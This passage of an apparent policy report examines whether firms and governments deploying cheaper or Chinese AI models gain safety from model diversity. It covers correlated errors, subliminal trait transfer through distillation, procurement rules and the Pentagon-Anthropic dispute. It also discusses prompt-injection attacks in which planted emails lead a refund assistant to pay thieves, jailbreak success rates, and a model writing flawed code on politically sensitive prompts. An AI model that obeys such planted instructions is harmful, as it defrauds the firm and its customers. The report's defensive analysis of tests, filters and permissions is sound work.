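Zhang and colleagues also found that GLM-5.1's answers received the same verdict as those of Qwen 3.6-Plus, a model from a different company, on 80.1 percent of decisions, and the same verdict as those of its own predecessor, GLM-5, on 80.0 percent. These figures include decisions that both models got right, so they overstate the overlap in errors. But they show that two models from different companies can perform as similarly as two versions of one model.

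### Shared ancestry and distillation

Models from different companies may be alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and use the same tests, so different brand names are weak evidence of independence. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that when a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models.

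Distillation can make models more alike because the new model (the student) can pick up the mistakes of the one it learns from (the teacher). It can also carry over traits that aren't visible in the training data. *Nature* published an experiment on this by Cloud and colleagues in April 2026, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out a version of it:

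1. Instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. Ask it for something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to owls.
4. Train a student on the remaining output, starting from the same original model as the teacher.

The student can come to prefer owls even though it was trained only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning. Researchers don't yet know why some traits transfer and others don't.

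It is also unclear how far this applies when one company distils another's model, because the student and teacher usually start from different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* treats a shared starting model as a requirement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects, as they probably would when a developer distils a general-purpose assistant.

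American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. On 23 April 2026, the White House announced that it would help the industry detect such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). As the first section mentioned, Graphistry has suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled in this way, but this is unproven.

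If the accusations are true, a firm that pairs Claude with a Chinese model may get less variety than it expects. Even if they are false, the two models could share weaknesses because they learned from the same public text. In either case, the firm can't tell from this what the value of c is.

### When a cheap second model helps

To estimate c, the firm can send test attacks to the premium model and then try the successful ones on the cheap model. At a 2 percent success rate, about 20 of 1,000 planted emails would beat the premium model. If five of those also beat the cheap one, c is about 25 percent, but with so few emails the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. The firm would need a larger test to be confident that c is below its limit of 44 percent, and would have to repeat it whenever either model changed.

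A cheaper model can be safer than a more expensive one on some tasks. On the guideline questions in Zhang and colleagues' cancer test, GPT-5.5 made a dangerous commitment 20.6 percent of the time, such as choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The five open-weight models did so no more than 7.7 percent of the time. If a hospital paired GPT-5.5 with one of those models and acted only when both committed to a step, the combined rate of dangerous commitments could not exceed the cheaper model's rate, however much their errors overlapped. This would cause delays, because the cautious models sometimes identified the right next step but didn't commit to it.

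Adding a second model can do harm if the firm trusts the pair enough to relax other controls. Suppose the firm drops its rule that an employee must approve refunds above $100. A fraudulent email that gets both models to approve a refund can then cost the firm much more than before, and the two matching approvals may make the refund look safer than it is.

The firm can make shared weaknesses matter less by giving the second model different information. If the approver sees only the order record and the proposed refund, it never reads the thief's email, although the first model could still pass on a false explanation. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Some checks need only a short program, which can confirm that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded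 it and that the money is going back to the card used for the purchase.

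## Do government rules that favour several suppliers bring in less-tested models?

Rules that favour several suppliers could bring less-tested models into government, but there is little evidence that they have done so yet. The main American rule requires national security agencies to prepare to buy models quickly from several suppliers, and it sets no minimum test result. The Pentagon has since approved Grok for use, even though its developer, xAI, has a failing safety grade, but it had chosen xAI as a supplier before the rule existed.

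### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. But Anthropic was the first of the leading developers to get its models onto classified networks, and the military's classified work came to depend on its model, Claude.

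Anthropic then refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It had never before used this designation against an American firm (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*).

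Anthropic sued under two different laws, with different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it requires an adversary who means harm. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, as a 2018 procurement law uses the term, by training restrictions into Claude. Under this reading, a safeguard trained into a model can itself be a supply-chain risk.

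The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant to stop sabotage, not to punish a company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that developers will adopt fewer safeguards if the Pentagon can penalise any it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

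The former officials' argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. The ruling gives a developer a reason to drop limits on what its customer may do, but not to make a model easier to hijack, since the military would be the victim.

### Eight suppliers and a promise

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day, which is why some reports list eight (Breaking Defense, 2026). Several of these companies mainly provide computing or host other developers' models, so the number of suppliers doesn't show how many models are competing.

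Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said soon afterwards that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* also quotes Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, as saying that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers.

Michael gave a further reason in September. He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was worried about performance and availability, and a second supplier helps with both even if nobody has tested its model for safety.

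### What NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June doesn't order agencies to use several suppliers, though some reports say it does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to "review and update procurement processes" so that they can rapidly take on the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". An agency could update its processes and still buy from one company.

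The confusion probably has two sources. Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that an April draft urged agencies to use several providers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then described the signed version as directing the rapid onboarding itself, which is stronger than the memorandum's wording. The memorandum does generally favour using several suppliers. It attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations and instructs agencies to draw on diverse suppliers, large and small, including open-source ones.

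It also contains several provisions on testing:

- Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must carry out "rigorous" testing and evaluation.
- Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard test methods to the White House for review.
- Within the same period, they and the National Security Agency must write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices.
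- A separate plan for computing must include a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

None of these provisions requires a model to pass a specific test or reach a specific score. The new buying procedures and the new test methods also had the same deadline, so an agency could finish the procedures without waiting for the test methods.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a model the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make testing more useful, because a test result would stay valid for longer than it does for a commercial customer whose supplier updates the model unannounced. But the supplier would also need approval before repairing a dangerous flaw if the repair materially changed the model.

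Critics say the memorandum puts speed ahead of care. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. The campaign group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights "lip service". The memorandum does impose testing duties, but their effect will depend on methods that the public may never see, because it allows agencies to classify them.

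### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October. In late November, public information still did not show whether the agencies had finished their reviews or submitted their test methods.

The Pentagon issued new buying guidance on 20 October under an earlier order about political neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance gives contracting staff standard wording on which documents suppliers should provide to show that a language model is truthful and free of ideological bias. The Pentagon recognises in the guidance that suppliers further from the original developer will have less information. A host that resells someone else's model may be unable to describe how the developer trained it.

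Outsiders also have less information than before. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, removed details of its priorities and of most of its senior staff from its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence. A former military official told Vincent that this secrecy raises the risk of misuse.

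### How more suppliers could mean less testing

With several suppliers, the same testers have more models to assess. CAISI took up to 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. If a single government team needed 22 days for each new model, assessed one at a time, and each supplier released one every three months, the team could keep up with four suppliers but not five.

| Suppliers | New models a year | Days of testing needed | Days available per model |
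|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 88 | 91 |
| 4 | 16 | 352 | 23 |
| 8 | 32 | 704 | 11 |

The team has almost no time to spare with four suppliers, so with eight it must grow, skip some models or halve the time it spends on each.

The military's structure adds to the testing work. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's results. If all three wanted all 16 models from four suppliers, they could do 48 assessments between them. A shared standard would remove much of this work without lowering the quality of any test.

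A supplier quota could do more damage. If an agency needed three suppliers and only two had passed its tests, it would have to break the quota or relax the tests. NSPM-11 sets no quota, so the pressure to relax tests comes from officials' own wish for variety. Reflection's case suggests that this wish can be strong. The company signed its classified-network agreement before it had released any model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon therefore had no released product to test at that point. It could still have tested the later model, Beam, before anyone used it, because signing an agreement is only the first step towards deployment.

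### The 30-day target

Pressure to move fast affects testing more directly than the number of suppliers does. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". It listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks.

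Thirty days would be enough for an assessment like CAISI's, but Courtney writes that all three services routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. To meet the target, the Pentagon has to make that process several times faster, waive parts of it or start it before release.

Some of the speed could come from better methods. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that do parts of the authorisation paperwork, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. If the agents save time on forms, testers could have more time to test the model. Congress has also imposed some duties that the board cannot waive. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a policy on threats such as hijacking and jailbreaks, and a team to write testing procedures for AI models. Courtney sees the act as providing guardrails for the fast adoption that the strategy seeks, but says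 that neither sets out how the services can have both speed and guardrails.

Slow authorisation can also make a department less safe. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, attackers hijacked GPT-5.5 half as often as GPT-5.2 in the same agent framework. A department using GPT-5.2 that took six months to approve GPT-5.5 would spend those months with the more easily hijacked model. But newer models aren't always safer, and a department can't tell whether a new one is safer without testing it.

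### Grok at the Pentagon

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors. Until then, the platform had offered only Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both additions had clearance for sensitive but unclassified information.

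xAI, Grok's developer, had a weak public record on safety, including its F in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. In July 2025, the month the Pentagon chose xAI, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised these posts that September in a letter to Hegseth questioning the contract. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the chatbot rather than the underlying model. If so, the posts are poor evidence about a government version with different software, though they suggest that xAI had not tested the change well.

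The department argues for Grok mainly on the grounds of choice and speed. It says adding Grok helps it avoid depending on one vendor, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude.

The security clearance certifies that a computing environment can store and process sensitive data, but doesn't show whether the model lies about its work or obeys instructions hidden in a document. OpenAI and xAI got the same clearance on the same day, despite their very different public records on safety. The department may have tested how both models behave and not published the results.

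How much this matters depends on what Grok can do on the platform. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an inbox and that he couldn't build agents on it. Those limits would leave a hijacker little to exploit. Yet Edwards reports that the platform already had more than 100,000 custom agents in July. "Agent" may mean anything from a saved set of instructions to software that acts on its own.

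The Pentagon's adoption of Grok is only weak evidence that a multi-supplier rule lowers standards. The Pentagon chose xAI eleven months before NSPM-11, and officials had announced in December 2025 that Grok would join the platform. Grok joined almost nine months after that announcement, so the 30-day target doesn't seem to have rushed the process. The adoption does show that the department will take on a supplier with a poor safety grade, and that it gives variety as a reason.

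The Pentagon has also removed the models of Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, because of the dispute over permitted uses. A rule favouring several suppliers would normally have kept Anthropic as one of them.

### The case for competition

A buyer with several suppliers can insist on tests and drop any supplier that refuses. The Pentagon's experience with Claude shows how hard this is with only one supplier. The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended around 30 August, but on 10 September Michael said that only about 90 percent of classified work had moved off them. A supplier can refuse many of a customer's demands if it knows the customer needs more than six months to leave.

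A buyer that can easily leave has leverage over its supplier, because the contract is worth far more to the supplier than testing costs. Suppose a supplier would make $40 million in profit from a $200 million contract, the size of Anthropic's, and a good testing programme costs $1 million. The supplier should pay for the tests if refusing would raise its chance of losing the contract by more than 2.5 percentage points. A buyer with a replacement ready can easily make the threat to leave believable.

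An opinion article in Federal News Network, *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), argues more broadly for variety. It says that the government can inspect, audit and swap the parts of a system if they are built to be replaceable, and that open-weight models are especially useful because officials can test them directly. Such a system is harder to build, according to the article. Officials also need time to test the models for direct access to help.

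Competition improves safety testing only if the buyer asks for better testing. The January strategy's two primary procurement criteria are speed of delivery and "model objectivity", and neither measures resistance to hijacking. The October guidance shows that the Pentagon can make documents a formal part of a bid. It could use the same forms to request attack success rates, measured by a common method. The Pentagon did drop a supplier, but in a dispute over permitted uses. This shows a large buyer's power, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon will use that power to get better tests.

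### Governments outside the United States

The Pentagon's eight suppliers are all American, and separate rules restrict Chinese models in American defence work. Its policy is therefore weak evidence of whether a government that wants several suppliers would end up with a cheap Chinese model. Other governments have more reason to consider one. When the US government suspended overseas access to top American models in June 2026, a ministry in another country that used only those models would have been left without any.

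British government guidelines from 2020 already told public bodies buying AI to avoid both dependence on a single supplier and "black box" algorithms. Avoiding "black box" algorithms means asking suppliers for an explanation, which one with no published tests would struggle to give.

Singapore shows that a government programme can choose a Chinese model without a rule favouring several suppliers. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba says that Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, which makes it attractive to a programme meant to serve languages that American developers have often neglected.

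The change of supplier doesn't necessarily make the model less safe. In Nakao and Takemoto's medical tests, Qwen models did no worse on average than Gemma or Llama models, though those averages don't show how SEA-LION would perform. The further training that adapts Qwen to Malay or Thai could weaken its safeguards, and tests in English might not reveal this. A Singaporean agency that wants to use SEA-LION would need to test the adapted version in the languages residents use.

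American open-weight developers are competing for the same public customers. TechSpot reports that Reflection has taken part in a government-backed effort to develop models for South Korea. If such models become good enough, a government could run its own copy, adapt it to its language and avoid Chinese suppliers. The government would still have to find out how much testing the model had received.

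## Which rules and checks could keep untested models out of sensitive work?

Checks by the deployer would probably do most to keep untested models out of sensitive work, because the deployer decides what a model can read and do. Public rules are needed mainly where the deployer doesn't bear the consequences of the harm. The American rules described below ban some developers and require a good deal of disclosure, but none sets a minimum safety score for models.

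| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by origin | Every model from a named company or country, tested or not | Poorly tested models from anywhere else |
| Tests as a condition of purchase | Models that fail, whoever made them | Risks the tests leave out, and all private use |
| Duties on developers | Missing tests at large companies | Developers below the legal thresholds |
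| Checks by the deployer | Faults that matter in its own product | Harm that falls on outsiders |

### Section 1532 and the ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The section also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use these models on defence contracts but can still use them for other customers.

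For other Chinese developers, the section only requires the Defense Secretary to consider a ban. He may exclude models from any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if he decides they endanger national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes systems from those countries as already prohibited, which goes further than the statute. It also notes a separate section that requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek.

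The Secretary can waive the ban case by case on four grounds: research, testing for national security, military or intelligence operations, and "mission critical functions". The section doesn't define "mission critical functions", so the term could cover a lot. Whoever gets a waiver doesn't have to test the model first, but the Secretary must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk.

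The ban looks different when set beside the test results from earlier sections.

| Model | Developer's home | Under Section 1532 | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Banned | Jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Allowed unless the Secretary acts | Resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried |
| Kimi K3 | China | Allowed unless the Secretary acts | Joint government assessment of hacking ability only |
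| Grok | United States | Allowed | Developer graded F for safety |
| Mistral's models | France | Allowed | Developer graded F for safety |

The ban excludes one of the worst performers. But if the Secretary extended it to all Chinese developers, it would also exclude GLM-5.2, which two governments have tested, and still allow models from two companies with failing grades.

Origin is also hard to determine when one company builds on another's weights. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's "successor" models but doesn't mention models that others have retrained from DeepSeek's. A March 2026 draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, had a similar gap. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It's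 unclear whether Cursor's Composer 2, an American product built with Moonshot's Kimi, would qualify.

Still, a model's Chinese origin is a fair guide to whether its developer has published safety test results. SemiAnalysis found published results for under 4 percent of the Chinese releases it checked. An origin ban is also much easier to apply than a test, since an official only has to look up who made the model.

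### The wider restrictions of summer 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July led the White House to consider much broader limits. The New York Times reported that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times had earlier reported that the White House was leaning towards bans on specific models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

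Supporters of restrictions have arguments that don't depend on test scores. Just Security cites the US ban on the antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024. The Commerce Department reasoned that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence, so its software was an unacceptable risk however well it worked. The article also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Ordinary coding tests could miss a fault like that, and code written for a start-up may later be used by a defence contractor.

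The companies on the other side argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. More than 230 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a July letter defending open-weight models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes the letter's warning that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter also says that open models keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July supports the claim that open models help defenders.

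Both sides had money at stake. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals that were undercutting their prices, even though OpenAI signed the letter. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

Another objection is practical, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A Just Security article accepts this objection, although it argues for restrictions. A ban on hosting would cut off firms that rent Chinese models from American companies, but a firm with its own copy could keep using it, and that use would be harder to see.

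After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for government review of models before release is voluntary and does not cover open models. Executive Order 14409 encourages this kind of early access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that a trade blacklist, supply-chain restrictions and an official warning against Chinese models were all still possible.

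None of these wider restrictions appears to have become a rule by November 2026. OpenRouter, an American company, still offered DeepSeek's models at the end of that month, which suggests that no hosting ban was in force. Section 1532 and the intelligence agencies' DeepSeek ban still applied, but only to government work.

Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have changed the incentives more than a ban. The refund firm would pay its host $5,000 a month for the cheap model, while a single incident costs the firm and its customers $45,000 together. If the host were liable, one incident would cost it nine months of revenue from that firm. The host would have to test the model, raise its price or stop offering it. Many hosts would probably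 stop, because nobody can guarantee that a model is secure.

### Testing before the government buys

Section 1533 of the same defence act applies to models from any country. It sets up a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, which the Congressional Research Service says must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The intelligence agencies must also write testing standards that cover safety, among other qualities. Unlike Section 1532, these provisions could keep out a poorly tested American model. Like NSPM-11, they set no pass mark. How many poorly tested models they keep out depends on what officials write and on whether a buyer has to reject a model that does badly.

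For civilian agencies, CAISI has signed an agreement with GSA that NIST says will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform for giving agencies access to AI models. Testing at that stage is well timed because the government can still decline to buy a model, and one assessment could serve every agency that uses the platform. NIST's brief description doesn't include a minimum score that models must reach.

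GSA also has a new clause for its AI contracts, in force since 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the March draft also included an origin ban, which prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". That would have excluded Mistral as well as DeepSeek. GSA dropped the prohibition in June. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must now "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the United States, but the clause does not ban others.

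The table lists the parts of the clause most relevant to safety. It draws on MeriTalk, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

| Provision | Type |
|---|---|
| 30 days' written notice before the contractor adds or replaces a model | Notice |
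| Notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails | Notice |
| Disclosure of any changes made to the model for a foreign government | Disclosure |
| Test methods related to "unbiased AI principles", if the government asks | Disclosure |
| Best efforts to vet subcontractors, shown partly by their own statements | Vetting |
| A way for officials to oversee the system and step in | Product feature |
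| The government's right to run automated assessments, including for safety | Optional testing |

So the clause is mainly a disclosure rule. It lets the government test a model for safety and suspend it at any time, but it doesn't require the contractor or the agency to run a safety test before using it. An agency that wants results from hijacking tests has to run the tests itself or ask for the results separately.

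The notice periods could still help. A month's warning of a new model leaves time for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, if testers are available. A contractor that uses default routing would struggle to give 30 days' notice of each added model, because Microsoft can change the pool its router draws on. The contractor would be safer with a fixed list.

A weakness of the seven-day rule is that a contractor can report that a model's guardrails have become weaker only if it has measured them before and after the change, so a contractor that never tests will have little to report.

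Much of the argument over the clause was about who should be responsible for an open-weight model. Nvidia objected that the June draft put duties on developers who might never see government data. Palantir, which sells software platforms to the government, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control. GSA gave Nvidia most of what it wanted, because the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers, Z.ai doesn't handle that data and has no duties to the government. Palantir got less, since the contractor is still responsible for the models it supplies.

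This arrangement leaves the duty with the contractor, which may know little about how the model was trained. But the contractor chose the model and can pick another if the developer won't answer its questions.

The clause also doesn't apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It may therefore not cover a consultant who uses DeepSeek to draft a report for a civilian agency. Section 1532 would forbid the same use on a defence contract.

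### A proposal to test Chinese models first

A Just Security article proposes tests followed by restrictions. CAISI and its allies would regularly test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST would then work with American developers on standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. NIST can't make its standards binding, but other bodies can. The article cites SP 800-171, which began as guidance on protecting sensitive information and is now a condition of defence contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department would use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

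These standards would be better than a ban based on origin alone, because models from every country, including China and the United States, would have to meet them to count as safe.

The article also says that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but that depends on tests and thresholds that nobody has written. GLM-5.2 would have passed a hijacking test based on CAISI's public attacks, while some of Chen and colleagues' attacks worked even on GPT-5.5. A threshold strict enough to fail every Chinese model on hijacking might fail most American ones too. The ideology test would fail Chinese models, but for a fault that has little to do with whether an assistant can handle refunds safely.

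### Duties on developers in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whatever it earns. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

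Releasing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. But developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to give technical documentation to the companies that build on those models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois's audit requirement also starts at $500 million in revenue.

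Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the revenue threshold. DeepSeek's reported revenue for the first seven months of 2026 would come to about $121 million over a full year, which would also fall below the threshold. Alibaba's revenue is far above it, so some low-cost developers would still be covered.

A revenue threshold is a poor fit for open-weight models because it counts the developer's sales, not the model's use. If one DeepSeek model kept up its 100 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter for a year, at 10 cents per million tokens, it would bring in $520 million, just over the $500 million threshold. But many hosts share those sales, so DeepSeek could stay far below the threshold while its model is used as much as a large company's.

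Computing thresholds can miss efficient developers too. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and 3 percent of California's. Newer models are larger and may exceed the European threshold.

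When a low-cost developer does cross it, the AI Act allows fines large enough to matter: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is only about $3 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. A fine would be harder to collect from a company with no European office.

A developer could comply fully with these laws without ever publishing how often its model follows instructions in a planted email, which the refund firm needs to know. The laws are aimed at disasters such as biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of control over a model. European developers send their detailed reports to regulators, not customers.

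### Checks the refund firm could afford

The refund firm would save $45,000 a month with the cheap model. It could spend part of that on six checks, at costs invented for this example:

| Check | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of approved models | $500 |
| Hijacking and conduct tests on its own assistant | $4,000 |
| A filter on incoming email, at 1 cent a task | $1,000 |
| Narrow permissions | $1,000 |
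| An employee who approves risky actions | $10,000 |
| A lawyer's time on contract terms | $500 |
| **Total** | **$17,000** |

The firm could afford all six and keep $28,000 a month.

Each entry on the approved list should name the model, its host and its settings. In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 behaved very differently on Moonshot's service than on Together's. The list should also cover any backup model.

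Most of the testing budget would pay for an engineer's time. Running 300 planted emails through the cheap model would cost $15 at 5 cents each. If none of the attacks succeeded, the firm could be fairly confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1 percent of the time. It should run the tests before the switch and again whenever the model, host or settings change.

Narrow permissions limit theft even when an email fools the model. The firm could let the assistant see only orders linked to the sender's email address and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. A thief who hadn't ordered anything would then have much less to steal.

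The next table shows what the checks might do together. It uses the hijacking rates that Chen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. It assumes that the filter stops half of planted emails, and that the permissions and the employee stop nine in ten of the remaining successful hijackings.

| Stage | Cheap model | Premium model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted emails that arrive in a month | 50 | 50 |
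| Emails that get past the filter | 25 | 25 |
| Emails the model obeys | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Incidents after permissions and approval | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Without the checks, the cheap model would have about 21 incidents a month and the premium model about nine. The 12 extra incidents would cost the firm $108,000 and its customers $432,000, so both would lose from the switch. With the checks, the cheap model would cause only 0.6 extra incidents, which would cost the firm and its customers $27,000 in total, less than the $45,000 saving. It would also have far fewer incidents than the premium model without the checks.

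These figures hold only if each layer fails independently. If the emails that get past the filter are also the ones most likely to fool the model, more attacks will succeed. A thief could also learn which requests the employee tends to approve.

Smaller firms can afford fewer of these protections out of their savings. The list, tests, permissions and lawyer cost $6,000 a month regardless of the number of tasks. The filter and the employee's time cost more as tasks increase. After paying for those two, the firm saves 34 cents a task, so it needs about 18,000 tasks a month to cover the $6,000. A firm with 10,000 tasks would save $4,500 a month, but the full set of protections would cost it $7,100. It could still afford the list, the filter and narrow permissions for $1,600, but it would have to rely on other people's tests or test less often.

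Contract terms can help a firm recover some losses from an incident but won't prevent one. Commercial software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to a year's fees. That would be $600,000 for the premium model and $60,000 for the cheap one, and the smaller sum would cover one and a third incidents. If the firm runs downloaded weights itself, it may have nobody to claim from, since common open licences such as MIT offer the software "as is".

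The firm also can't easily avoid responsibility to its own customers by blaming the model. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund.
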